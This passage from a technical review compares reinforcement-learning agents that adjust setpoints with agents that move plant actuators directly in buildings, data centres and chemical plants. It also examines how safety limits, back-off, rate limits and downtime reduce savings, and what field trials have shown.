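*Reinforcement Learning for Building Control* (2025), a conference paper from Coventry University, tests both arrangements in two simulated buildings, one heated by a heat pump through a water circuit and the other served by an air system. In each building, the researchers trained agents with three standard algorithms (PPO, DQN and A2C), both to choose setpoints and to command the actuators directly. They compared these agents with a conventional PI controller:

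| Change from the PI controller | Setpoint agents | Direct agents |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort | More than 99% lower | More than 80% lower |
| Energy cost | 4.8–5.0% higher | 1.8–3.2% higher |

The setpoint agents needed 48–79% fewer training steps than the direct agents, probably because the existing loop already controls the temperature, which a direct agent must first learn to do. The difference matters little in a fast simulation but a great deal on a live plant. At one decision every five minutes, a direct agent that needed 100,000 decisions would train for 347 days, while a setpoint agent would train for 73 to 181 days.

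The setpoint agents also gave steadier commands to the actuators. Over a 14-day test, the paper reports a 38% reduction in the commands' standard deviation, which it calls variance. The actual variance was about 62% lower. Steadier commands often mean less wear, but standard deviation measures how widely the commands spread, not how often they change. For example, a valve that stays open for one week and closed for the next has a large standard deviation but hardly any wear.

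The setpoint agents provided more comfort and the direct agents cost less to run, so which is better depends on how much a manager would pay for the extra comfort. Part of the difference may come from how the rewards weighted comfort and cost. A reward that penalised discomfort more heavily might have made the direct agents provide more comfort at a higher cost. A fairer test would train both kinds of agent with several discomfort penalties and compare their energy costs at the same level of comfort.

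The percentages also don't show how uncomfortable the buildings were to begin with. If the PI controller let a room drift 3 °C from its target, an 80% reduction leaves 0.6 °C and a 99% reduction leaves 0.03 °C, and few occupants would notice the difference. If the original drift was 10 °C, the direct agents would still leave the room 2 °C off. The researchers also kept the electricity price constant, so neither kind of agent could save money by reacting to a price jump, which is where direct access to the compressor might help most.

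### Direct control against Guideline 36

Guideline 36, a set of control sequences from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, is a stronger baseline than a PI controller with fixed setpoints. It adjusts setpoints by rule, for example by lowering the pressure in the air ducts step by step until too many rooms need more air.

*Deploying deep reinforcement learning for low-level HVAC control in multi-zone buildings* (Savino, Razzano and colleagues, 2025) compared Guideline 36 with direct learned control in a simulation of four classrooms and a corridor in Turin. Every 15 minutes, the learned agents set the speed of the central fan, the positions of two dampers and the opening of a heating or cooling valve. Guideline 36 rules still controlled the air supply to each room. One agent observed every room's temperature, and the other observed only the total amount by which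 room temperatures were above or below their permitted range.

Savino and colleagues trained both agents on a building in use all day, then also tested them on schedules they had not seen. The table gives their energy use relative to Guideline 36:

| Season and hours of use | Agent that observes each room | Agent that observes totals |
|---|---|---|
| Winter, all day | −16% | −14% |
| Winter, afternoons only | +4% | −0.4% |
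| Winter, mornings only | −4% | +0.7% |
| Summer, all day | −17% | −17% |
| Summer, afternoons only | −19% | +10% |
| Summer, mornings only | −16% | −10% |

The agents did well on the schedule they had trained on, but about half of each test period used the same month of weather as their training. Their results on new schedules were mixed. In summer, the second agent cooled the building for 74 hours before people arrived, which wasted energy when they came only in the afternoon. Savino and colleagues had adjusted Guideline 36 by hand for each new schedule and left the agents unchanged, so the agents had the harder task.

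How the agents saved energy in winter matters for the choice of interface. Guideline 36 relied mainly on electric resistance heaters near the rooms. The first agent sent warmer air from the central unit, which cut the heaters' consumption by 5,831 kWh. Warming that air took only 984 kWh more electricity because a heat pump did the heating. The heat pump ran at low intensity for about 860 hours under this agent, nearly twice as long as under Guideline 36.

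A supervisor could do much of this by raising the setpoint for the central air temperature and starting earlier, with a PI loop still moving the valve. The agents acted only every 15 minutes, so their advantage did not come from fast reactions either. The 16% saving therefore does not measure the value of direct access to the actuators.

Savino and colleagues, however, give two reasons to doubt supervisory agents. They cite an earlier study in which learned agents that chose setpoints did about as well as Guideline 36, with no clear advantage in energy or comfort. They add that PID loops often need retuning when their setpoints keep changing. They did not test a setpoint agent in their own building but propose that comparison for future work.

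### Coordination through setpoints

An agent that adjusts only setpoints can still coordinate a plant whose parts interact strongly. *Reinforcement Learning Supervisory Control with Fuzzy-Logic Reward for Multistage Gas Compression* (Torraca Neto, Giraldo and colleagues, 2026) simulates an offshore platform with separate compressor trains for exporting gas, handling carbon dioxide and injecting gas into the reservoir. The trains share pipes, so a change in one shifts the pressures in the others.

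The agent could make small, bounded changes to four pressure setpoints and one flow target. PI loops moved the equipment, and separate loops protected the compressors from surge, a reversal of flow that can develop within seconds and damage the machine. When the gas flow suddenly rose by 20 kg/s, the total tracking error was 54% lower than with fixed setpoints, and 56% lower on a measure that gives more weight to errors that persist. Nonlinear MPC that used the same setpoints tracked similarly, within 4–5%, but took about 55 times as long to compute.

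The agent also broke temperature limits more often than either of the other controllers. It had 80–90% more violations than the MPC controller, and their total size was about 40% larger. The loops held pressures and flows, not temperatures, and the agent's reward penalised overheating but did not prevent it. Torraca Neto and colleagues conclude that a real platform would need hard enforcement of the limits. A reference governor or a predictive safety filter could provide this, but might reduce the improvement in tracking.

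The agent also apparently acted at every simulation step, ten times a second, which is unusually fast for a supervisor. An agent that changes its setpoints once a minute might achieve less. On the other hand, the test may have been harder than the training, because each training run ended after 300 simulated seconds and the test disturbance came after 400. The experiment did not include an agent that moved the valves directly, so it shows what changing the setpoints adds, but not what is lost by acting only through them.

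### Fixed settings instead of a live agent

Some plants have inputs that no loop adjusts and whose best values may hardly change. An agent can find these values in a simulation and then let a PID controller run the plant. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tests this on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated machine with delayed effects and conflicting goals. The controller has to raise an output from 50 to 70 while keeping energy use and wear low.

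The machine has three inputs. "Velocity" drives the output, "gain" makes the machine more responsive but raises its energy use, and "shift" is a calibration that affects wear. The PID controller moves only the velocity. The best direct agent moved all three inputs and settled on a gain of −1 and a shift of +1. Gu and colleagues then fixed these two values and retuned the PID controller. In the scores below, a number closer to zero is better:

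| Controller | Score |
|---|---|
| PID, neutral gain and shift | −291.56 |
| Best direct agent | −204.92 |
| PID, with the agent's gain and shift | −203.46 |

The PID controller thus matched the best direct agent once it had the right settings, and it was far more dependable. Gu and colleagues trained 50 agents with each of three algorithms. With two of the algorithms, agents either solved the task or failed badly, depending on the random start of training. One failed agent drove the output to 100 instead of 70. The third algorithm gave inconsistent results.

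This experiment supports PID control more than it supports reinforcement learning. The agent's two settings are both at the ends of their ranges, so engineers would probably have found them in nine tests by trying a low, middle and high value for each input. The target also stayed at 70. In a plant where the best gain and shift depended on the weather or the feed, fixed values would lose some of the benefit, and an agent would have to keep adjusting both settings.

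### A column that operators adjusted by hand

The clearest case for direct control comes from a working plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials distills butadiene to make synthetic rubber. On one column, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that neither PID nor more advanced controllers had fully solved this problem, so a learned supervisor would have had no suitable loop to send setpoints to.

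Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at the company, says it chose this column for that reason and did not want to replace controllers that already worked well. Engineers from ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa built a simulator from plant data and trained the agent on it. If they could not explain the agent's behaviour or see a clear energy benefit, they trained it further. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that the company also used ENEOS Materials' data analyses to modify the model.

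For the next six months, the agent ran in advisory mode. Operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the valve settings they accepted. Google's operators had found this too laborious, but the operators in Yokkaichi already moved the valves every 15 minutes, so the trial mainly added the work of checking the recommendations.

The agent then controlled both valves for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The operators never had to take over, and the column made no off-specification product. Adjusting the valves by hand every 15 minutes would have taken about 3,360 adjustments. Over the following year, the agent handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C and daily changes in the feed, and the column used about 40% less steam than under manual control. In March 2023, ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant would officially adopt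 the agent. The agent has now run for more than four years.

This is strong evidence that direct control can last in a real plant, but weaker evidence for the 40% figure. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article, and the published account describes no trial that alternated between the agent and the operators, the way BCOOLER's trial alternated between the agent and the automatic rules. The figure is much higher than BCOOLER's 9–13% partly because BCOOLER replaced well-tuned automatic rules, while this agent replaced operators who could adjust the valves only every 15 minutes. Nobody tested whether a new level loop with a learned supervisor above it would have saved as much.

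The safeguards also work differently when an agent moves valves directly. ENEOS Materials kept the agent within rule-based limits, but a limit on a valve's position constrains the plant's state less than a limit on a setpoint does. Suppose a column can hold 3 m³ more liquid before the level becomes dangerous, and the permitted valve positions still let in 0.1 m³ per minute more than flows out. The column reaches the dangerous level in 30 minutes without the agent breaking any limit. A working level loop would have brought the two flows back into balance. The ENEOS plant therefore also relied on its existing alarms and interlocks, and Sakura says that the agent "was never the only safety barrier".

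Returning to conventional control is also harder. When a supervisor stops, the PID loops can hold its last setpoint, but if a direct agent stops and the valves stay where they are, nothing corrects the level until someone starts adjusting them again. The operators in Yokkaichi can switch the agent off at any time, but they would then have to adjust these two valves by hand, which they have rarely had to do for four years. Direct control by an agent is reasonable on this column because a person who acted every 15 minutes could control it, but it would not be reasonable for a compressor close to surge.

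### Learned control as a standard function

In 2023, customers who wanted Yokogawa's learned controller had to buy separate hardware, access to a training service and a licence. The controller has since become part of CENTUM, the company's main control system. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces that the new version has AI functions as standard, including support for "AI control". Sales began on 19 November 2026.

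*L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (Le Fil IA, 2026) reports that Yokogawa's agent runs as a block inside the controller that also executes the PID loops, and that operators monitor it from their usual screens as they would a PID loop. AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles, and no person reviews them before publication. If the report is correct, the agent no longer depends on a connection to an outside computer, which removes one common cause of reversion and one route for intruders. But a failure of the controller could then stop the agent and the PID loops together.

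ENEOS Materials deliberately avoided using direct control where a loop already worked, so its results do not support using it there, though easier installation may tempt plants to do so.

### Choosing the interface

The choice depends mainly on whether a good loop exists and on how long the plant can safely run with its actuators fixed:

| Situation | Better interface |
|---|---|
| A loop works well and settles between the agent's decisions | Setpoints |
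| A loop is slow or oscillates because of poor tuning | Setpoints, after engineers retune the loop |
| An input has no loop, and its best value rarely changes | A fixed setting, found in simulation |
| No loop does the job, and operators already control the plant by hand | Direct control, after a long advisory period |
| No loop does the job, and the plant can become unsafe within seconds | A new fast controller first, then setpoints |

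If a loop works well but faster setpoint changes would help the plant, engineers can first try a shorter decision interval or a looser rate limit. In the price example, a supervisor that could move the setpoint by up to 1 °C every minute could keep the compressor close to 40% with the PI loop still in place. Direct control is worth considering only if the remaining loss is large and the agent can react about as fast as the loop it replaces.

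A plant can also use both interfaces, as Texaco's refinery did in 1959 and the two BCOOLER plants did in their trials.

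## How much benefit do tight limits take away?

A limit on the agent's setpoints reduces the benefit only when the best setpoint lies outside the limit. The loss then depends on how the plant's costs change between the limit and the best setpoint.

Suppose that the incumbent holds the chilled water at 7 °C, the cheapest temperature today is 11 °C, and the agent may go no higher than 9 °C. The distance to the optimum is $D$ = 4 °C and the permitted move is $b$ = 2 °C. Near an optimum, cost curves are usually close to quadratic. Here, warmer water saves compressor power but makes the pumps work harder, and at 11 °C the two effects balance. After a move of $x$ degrees, the cost exceeds its minimum by $c(D-x)^2$, so the agent captures this share of the possible gain:

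$$\frac{cD^2-c(D-b)^2}{cD^2}=2\beta-\beta^2,\qquad \beta=\frac{b}{D}.$$

Half the distance therefore gives 75% of the gain. If the cost instead falls in a straight line until the plant reaches a constraint, half the distance gives only 50%:

| Share of the distance allowed | Gain captured, quadratic cost | Gain captured, linear cost |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44% | 25% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 75% | 94% | 75% |
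| 90% | 99% | 90% |

With a quadratic cost, the last few degrees before the optimum add little benefit. But the optimum changes with the weather and the load. Suppose the existing setpoint is 7 °C, and the optimum is 8 °C on half the days and 11 °C on the others. A cap of 9 °C affects only the 11 °C days, but it removes 24% of the total gain because the possible gain on those days is 16 times as large.

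### A range that cost three cents

Li and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, widened an agent's range in a calibrated simulation of a two-storey office building in California. The agent chose setpoints for the supply air and for the heating water, which had to stay between 37 and 82 °C. Li and Zhang lowered the bottom of the water range to 27 °C and retrained the agent with the same algorithm. They also ran the building all day at the lowest permitted settings. The test day was a mild one in July:

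| Control | Lowest water temperature allowed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | – | $41.27 |
| Agent, training data included the schedule's records | 37 °C | $37.18 |
| Agent, trained only on its own experience | 37 °C | $35.57 |
| Agent, trained only on its own experience | 27 °C | $35.51 |
| Lowest settings all day | 37 °C | $35.51 |
| Lowest settings all day | 27 °C | $35.48 |

The extra 10 °C saved three cents a day at the lowest settings and six cents for the trained agent. Starting an agent from the schedule's records cost far more: $1.61 a day, or 96% of the gap between the first agent and the lowest settings. The schedule had heated the water to 77 °C during working hours, and the agent never fully unlearned this.

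The best water setpoint was at the bottom of its range all day, but a wider range could have saved at most seven cents a day, the entire cost of gas. Almost all the remaining cost was electricity for fans and pumps, which the agent could not switch off. The lack of an off switch was probably the limit that cost the most, though Li and Zhang did not test an agent that had one. They expect different results in cold weather, when the boiler has to run and the lowest settings no longer keep people comfortable.

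### Back-off

The linear column of the first table matters most in chemical plants. According to *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control*, the most economical steady operating point in such plants generally lies where constraints meet. A plant cannot run exactly there, because the next disturbance would push it over. Engineers therefore set the target a little inside the constraint, and they call the distance back-off. For an upper limit $y_{\max}$ and a setpoint $y_s$, Skogestad gives the back-off and its cost as

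$$B=y_{\max}-y_s,\qquad \text{loss}=\lambda B.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the constraint's shadow price, the amount the plant would save if the limit were loosened by one unit. If warmer water saves 10 kW per degree, a back-off of 1 °C gives up 10 kW of savings whenever the limit keeps the agent from raising the temperature further. In Li and Zhang's building, the shadow price of the water limit was about 0.3 cents per degree per day.

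Better control allows a smaller back-off. Process engineers call this "squeeze and shift", because they squeeze the variation and then shift the setpoint closer to the limit. Boder compares advanced control to cruise control, which can hold a car at 69 mph where the limit is 70. A driver whose speed wanders by 5 mph has to aim for 65.

The loops under a learned supervisor help in the same way. In the earlier example, a rise in load warmed the water by 0.17 °C with the PI loop, and by 0.71 °C when an agent moved the compressor directly every five minutes. To stay within the limit during that disturbance, the supervisor needs a back-off worth 1.7 kW, while the direct agent needs one worth 7.1 kW. The smaller back-off recovers part of the benefit that a plant loses by keeping the agent away from the actuators.

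Some limits need no back-off. Skogestad notes that the controller's integral term is enough when only the average matters, as with a daily energy budget. But if there is no back-off from a hard limit, the safeguards may reject harmless setpoints, as they did in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*.

The right back-off, or margin kept from a limit, depends on the cost of a violation. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) discusses an antibody production process in which at least 35% of the product must carry a certain sugar pattern. Operating at exactly 35% is cheapest, but any product below 35% is waste. The paper adds a margin to a predictive safety filter and recommends adjusting the margin to minimize the combined cost of violations and of operating away from the optimum.

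The same calculation is simple for the chilled water if its deviations from the setpoint follow a normal distribution. Suppose that each degree of back-off costs €1 per hour, and that a violation costs $V$ for each hour it lasts. The expected hourly cost is $B + V\,P(\text{deviation}>B)$, and these back-offs minimise it:

| Standard deviation of the water temperature | Cost of a violation | Best back-off | Expected cost per hour |
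|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 °C | €20 per hour | 0.54 °C | €0.61 |
| 0.2 °C | €200 per hour | 0.69 °C | €0.75 |
| 0.1 °C | €20 per hour | 0.30 °C | €0.33 |

Making violations ten times as expensive adds only 0.15 °C to the best back-off, so a manager who can only roughly estimate the cost of a violation can still choose a reasonable back-off. Halving the variation saves more than any change in the back-off could. But real plants have more large deviations than a normal distribution predicts, so they need a somewhat larger back-off.

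Engineers can also build back-off into an agent's training. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) tightens each constraint by an amount $b_j$, so the agent learns to stay inside a smaller region than the real constraints allow. A numerical search then looks for the smallest values of $b_j$ at which the agent meets the real constraints with a chosen probability. Larger values are safer but keep the agent further from the limits than necessary.

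BCOOLER's margin of one standard deviation was a back-off that changed at every decision. In the invented example with three candidates, it raised power use by 30 kW, because it removed the candidate that would have used 370 kW and left the agent with one that used 400 kW. As more data bring the networks' predictions closer together, this kind of back-off shrinks, and the agent can save more energy even if nobody changes a limit.

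### Rate limits

Suppose the best chilled-water temperature swings 3 °C either way over a day, following the weather. If the swing is a sine wave, the optimum moves fastest as it crosses the middle, at

$$3\times\frac{2\pi}{24}\approx 0.8\ \text{°C per hour}.$$

The agent's rate limit of 0.5 °C every five minutes allows 6 °C per hour, so it doesn't reduce the benefit. It would start to do so only if the 24-hour temperature swing took about three hours instead.

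By contrast, if a price jump moves the optimum by 4 °C at once, the agent needs eight decisions to reach it. With a quadratic cost, this delay loses as much as ignoring the price jump completely for 11 minutes. If the high price lasts an hour, that is 18% of the possible gain. If it lasts only 15 minutes, the agent never reaches the optimum and loses 57%. These figures exclude losses while the agent returns to the original setpoint after the price drops, which takes just as long.

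Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, measured the effect of rate limits in a simulation of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They used 47,186 records from 2023, taken at ten-minute intervals. For each record, an optimiser chose the water flow and the supply temperature that used the least energy while keeping the returning water at or below 42 °C. They then ran the same optimiser with limits of 50 kg/s and 1 °C on each ten-minute change:

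| What the optimiser could change | Rate limits | Energy saved | Records above 42 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow only | No | 20.4% | 2 |
| Flow and temperature | No | 30.1% | 0 |
| Flow and temperature | Yes | 27.8% | 9 |

With the rate limits, 92.4% of the saving remained. The temperature limit is equivalent to 6 °C per hour, which should not reduce the saving if only the weather changes the optimum. But the computer's heat output can change much faster than the weather. Without limits, the optimiser sometimes changed the flow by 189 kg/s and the temperature by 4.4 °C in one step, which could damage pipes and heat exchangers.

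Taking the temperature setpoint away from the agent reduced the benefit by 9.7 percentage points, about four times the 2.3 points lost to the rate limits. The cooling tower fans used 73% of the energy, and changing the flow alone did not reduce that. Which setpoints an agent may change can therefore matter more than how fast it may change them.

The rate limits also made the plant slightly less safe. The water temperature exceeded its limit nine times with them and never without them, though it always stayed below the equipment's own limit of 45 °C. Jadhav and Liu attribute the excesses to the pumps, which were already at full capacity, but the optimiser without rate limits had the same pumps. It could lower the supply temperature at once, whereas the rate-limited optimiser had to lower it a degree at a time. An emergency rule let the flow change faster than its rate limit when the water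 became too warm, and a similar rule for the supply temperature might have prevented some of the excesses.

The test used an optimiser with an exact model, not a learned agent, and looked at one record at a time. An agent that anticipates a rise in load can start adjusting setpoints early, so it should lose less of the benefit under the same rate limit. Applications where the whole benefit comes from reacting quickly can lose much more. Jadhav and Liu cite work on energy storage in which such limits reduced trading profits by 10–35%.

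Another analysis of Frontier's data suggests that limits take away far more. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) estimates that the plant could have recovered up to 82.1 MWh of cooling energy, but only 13.4 MWh if every action had to pass explicit checks. Part of that 84% reduction may be energy that was never recoverable, because some of the checks remove implausible predictions, such as a total power use lower than that of the computers alone. The 13.4 MWh figure is only an order-of-magnitude guide, according to the paper.

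### Time out of service

An agent saves nothing while the incumbent is in control. If it saves 12% when it runs and runs for 80% of the time, the overall saving is

$$0.12\times0.80=9.6\%,$$

provided that the plant uses energy evenly. If the agent tends to drop out on hot afternoons, the missing 20% of hours might account for 35% of the energy, and the saving falls to 7.8%. For BCOOLER, the loss would have been smaller than such a calculation suggests, because it saved less in hot weather anyway.

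The procedure for restarting the agent may matter more than the number of reversions. At BCOOLER's sites, the agent could not resume until Trane flipped a switch. If a brief sensor fault removes an agent at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody restarts it until 8 a.m. on Monday, the plant runs without it for 62 hours, and that week's saving falls from 12% to 7.6%. An automatic restart after two hours without a fault would have reduced the saving by only about 0.1 percentage points. A plant can keep the manual switch for serious violations and let the agent resume automatically after a lost connection.

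Back-off and reversion also affect each other. Suppose an agent saves 11.4% at a setpoint of 10 °C and is out of service 2% of the time. At 10.3 °C it would save 12%, but small disturbances would trigger the monitor more often and keep the agent out of service 10% of the time. The overall saving would be 11.2% at the lower setpoint and 10.8% at the higher one, so the more cautious setting would save more energy.

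### Evidence from working plants

Google accepted smaller savings when it narrowed its data-centre agent's operating range. Gamble and Gao wrote in 2018 that Google would widen the range as the technology matured, but no later Google publication seems to report that it did so or what effect this had.

Savings rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months, which Gamble and Gao attribute to the growth in training data over the same period, from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Their plan to widen the agent's range later suggests that the range stayed the same during those months. If so, the agent achieved most of its savings within the narrow limits. But the published curve is a trailing twelve-month average, which can rise even if the agent learns nothing. For example, if the average at launch covered a year at 12%, an agent that saved a constant 36% from its first day would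 also have raised the average to 30% after nine months.

BCOOLER's overly tight limits could reduce savings in two ways. When they ruled out every action, control returned to the existing rules, so the agent spent less time in control. When they blocked settings that the rules had used, the agent could perform worse than the rules because it could not copy them. A simple precaution is to check a year of the rules' past settings against the proposed limits before the agent starts, and to examine every setting that would have been blocked.

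The engineers and Trane relaxed these limits during the project, but nobody measured how much the limits had reduced the benefit. BCOOLER's savings grew over time in one of the trials. Luo and colleagues suggest more data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather as reasons. The relaxed limits may also have contributed.

The closest thing to a field measurement comes from conventional control. *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers* (Vargan, Puk and colleagues, 2024) examines an MPC controller on a distillation column at the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava. Operators there sometimes tighten a limit to get through a disturbance and should restore it afterwards. For 48 hours of operation, the paper calculates how much better the controller could have done with each limit at its design value. In one of those hours, seven limits were restricting the controller, and operators had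 tightened three of them. They restored one after 12 hours, while the other two needed investigation.

In the calculation, one of the three tightened limits cost about 300 times as much as another. Engineers can therefore sort the limits by cost to see which to restore first, and the refinery now uses this procedure. The amounts are less reliable than the order. Two unrelated limits had exactly the same shadow price, 9,999, which looks more like a penalty setting in the calculation than a market value. The losses also come from a steady-state model of the column, not from running it with both sets of limits.

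No public study appears to have varied the limits of a learned supervisor on a working plant while keeping the agent the same, perhaps partly because of the time it would take. An engineer could alternate between a narrow and a wide range from day to day, as BCOOLER's trial alternated between controllers. If the daily saving varied with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the plant would need about 44 days with each range to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 1-point difference would take 392 days with each range, or more than two years in total, and by then the agent and the equipment would both have changed.

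If an agent compares candidates, as BCOOLER does, there is an easier way to estimate the savings lost to each limit. The program can record the best candidate that each limit removed and how much energy the networks predicted it would save. Monthly totals of these predictions show roughly which limits prevent the most savings. The totals will usually be too high, because the agent has not operated outside its range and the rejected candidate with the largest predicted saving is often the one whose energy use the networks have underestimated.

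A limit that never moves wastes energy and also keeps the agent from getting the data that could show whether the limit is necessary. The remedy is to slightly widen the limit that wastes the most energy and collect data there. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar approach in another Google data-centre controller, which learned by moving each control at random in small steps within a safe range. Past data determined the range where they were available; otherwise, the range started narrow and expanded.

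## What have plants that run this way shown so far?

Apart from the work on Google's data centres and BCOOLER, most published trials of learned supervisors were in building heating and cooling systems. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed every peer-reviewed field test of the two methods that they could find. Of the 206 tests, only 23 used reinforcement learning, and the rest used MPC. In about 70% of the tests, the controller adjusted setpoints and left the existing loops in place. They tried to compare these tests with those in which the controller moved actuators directly, but too few tests were reliable enough to support a conclusion.

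### A hot day in Berkeley

Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, tested an agent in a 60 m² office at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with heated mannequins in place of workers. Between August and October 2023, the agent ran for nine days and a rule-based controller for 22. Every 15 minutes during the day, the agent chose a chilled-water setpoint of 6.7 or 10 °C and set the outdoor-air damper to 20% or 100% open. It therefore supervised the chiller but controlled the damper directly. A separate safety algorithm could override both choices if the room became much too warm.

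Guo and colleagues had planned to let the agent set the fan speed too. They narrowed its options because so many combinations made training very difficult, not for safety.

On mild days, the agent used 16.8% less energy than the rules. It cooled the room with outdoor air and raised the water setpoint. The rules kept the damper at 20% and the water at 6.7 °C during the day whatever the weather. Many buildings already have a simple rule that opens the damper when outdoor air is cool, so better rules might have achieved part of this saving without learning.

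On a hot day, the agent chose a water setpoint of 10 °C in the morning to save energy and did not lower it when the water became too warm to cool the room. Both setpoints were within the agent's limits, and the safety algorithm lowered the setpoint only an hour later, after the room had overheated.

Guo and colleagues could not establish why the agent failed, but they suggest three possible reasons: its training covered only four days of weather, the simulator may rarely have produced a room so far from its setpoint, and the training did not converge reliably. It was hot on only two of the days when the agent ran and one of the days when the rules ran, so the trial provides almost no evidence about savings when the building needs the most cooling.

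### A month in an occupied house

In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested a learned agent and an MPC controller in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. Each controller chose a thermostat setpoint every hour, and the thermostat's own logic ran the heat pump. The target was 20 °C by day and 18 °C at night. A large upward step in the setpoint would have switched on an inefficient electric backup heater, so the controllers had to raise it in stages. To protect against this waste, a limit has to apply to the setpoint's rate of change rather than its range.

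The agent did not need a simulator. It first learned to imitate a month of past operation, then updated itself every midnight. It ran from 23 January to 23 February 2025, and 23 of those days had enough data to analyse. Mulayim and colleagues compared them with 23 days of MPC and 65 days of the existing control, all from the winter of 2022–23:

| | Existing control | MPC | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
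| Energy saved, corrected for outdoor temperature | – | 20% | 22% |
| Energy saved, also corrected for indoor temperature | – | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied with the temperature | 7.6% | 9.3% | 14% |

About two-thirds of the agent's apparent saving came from keeping the house colder. The existing control had held a constant 21 °C, so the residents could have saved some of this energy by turning down the thermostat. After correction for indoor temperature, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's effect on energy use ranged from a 1% increase to a 15% reduction.

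The residents reported discomfort three times. The first report came on the second day, when the agent was still adjusting the balance between comfort and energy and chose colder setpoints. The other two times, the house was at 18 °C, the temperature the residents had said they preferred for that time.

Failures of outside software or measurement systems interrupted the agent five times, for an average of 34 hours each and about seven days in total. If the house used its normal amount of energy on those days, the overall saving for the month was about 17%, not 22%. The interruptions thus reduced the saving more than a typical rate limit would have. Each repair took between half a day and two days of work.

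The connection to the thermostat also affected what the agent learned. Its model used the air temperature in the return duct, but the thermostat had its own sensor and often stopped the heating earlier than the model predicted. When a command failed to reach the thermostat, the records paired the wrong action with the result. The model even predicted that sunshine would cool the house, though limited variety in the data probably contributed. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading each setpoint back from the thermostat before using the result for training.

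The researchers estimate that setting up the agent in another house would take about two engineer-days, compared with five for model predictive control. Installing sensors would add about four days in either case. They calculate that even one day of work could cost more than $1,000, or several years of savings in a typical home. Large plants can spread this cost over a much larger energy bill.

### Replacing a weak baseline

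A large saving can mean that the agent is good or that the old controller was bad. An experiment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee helps to separate the two. *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* (2024) compares a conventional controller, improved rules based on Guideline 36 and a learned controller in the laboratory's commercial building test facility. The researchers also used a calibrated simulation of the building to estimate savings over a year:

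| | Improved rules against old control | Learned controller against old control | Learned controller against improved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field tests | 45% | 66% | 38% |
| Simulated year | 42% | 54% | 21% |

The improved rules alone achieved about two-thirds of the learned controller's total saving in the field tests and more than three-quarters in the simulated year. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 66% saving even though a building that already follows Guideline 36 might save only 21%.

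The 38% in the table is the learned controller's energy saving relative to the improved rules. For every 100 units of energy the old controller used, the improved rules used 55 and the learned controller used 34, which is 38% less than 55. The three controllers ran in separate field tests, so differences in weather may explain part of the gap between the 38% and the 21% for a simulated year.

The choice of baseline also affects how much a learned controller is worth. Suppose a building spends €100,000 a year on heating and cooling, and the percentages from the simulated year apply to its bill. Better rules would save €42,000 a year. The learned controller would save another €12,000, and only that €12,000 can justify its extra cost and risk.

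An owner can first improve the plant's existing rules and measure the saving, then test the agent against the improved rules. Better rules also make the plant safer, because it returns to them whenever the agent is out of service.

### Small and short trials

Researchers often control a few rooms in a larger building and measure only the energy those rooms use. But if a controller lets one room cool down in winter, heat flows in from the neighbouring rooms, which then need more heating.

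Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, calculate the size of this error. If energy prices change slowly and are the same throughout the building,

$$\frac{\text{apparent saving}}{\text{true saving}} = 1+\frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}},$$

where $\alpha_{12}$ measures how easily heat flows between the controlled room and its neighbours, and $\alpha_{10}$ how easily it flows between the controlled room and the outdoors. A room with no outside surfaces has $\alpha_{10}=0$, so its apparent saving is entirely false.

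In one simulated example, a controller lowers the temperature in a quarter of a building during a five-day cold snap. Heating that quarter costs $1.83 less, an apparent saving of 18%. Heating the rest costs $1.21 more because heat flows from it into the cooler quarter, so the whole building saves only $0.62, or 1.5%. Of the 80 papers on commercial buildings in an earlier review, 46 describe trials in part of a building, and none of those explicitly corrects for this heat flow.

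Short trials can also inflate savings, through the kind of carryover that BCOOLER's trial had to correct for: the old controller has to reheat walls that the new one let cool. Khabbazi and colleagues found large differences between kinds of trial:

| Kind of saving | Less reliable trials | More reliable trials |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in commercial buildings | 27% (part of the building) | 13% (whole building) |
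| Cost in homes | 57% (less than a week) | 22% (a week or longer) |

The reviewers considered only 29% of the papers reliable. These papers describe trials that lasted at least a week, covered a whole building or a large part of one, and measured the old controller's performance instead of simulating it. The average cost saving was 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. Only 9% of all the papers gave a confidence interval for their savings.

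The house in Indiana meets these conditions, but the Berkeley office does not, because the review leaves out buildings smaller than 100 m². Its small size is a good reason not to expect 16.8% in a large office building, though it does not make the Berkeley result wrong.

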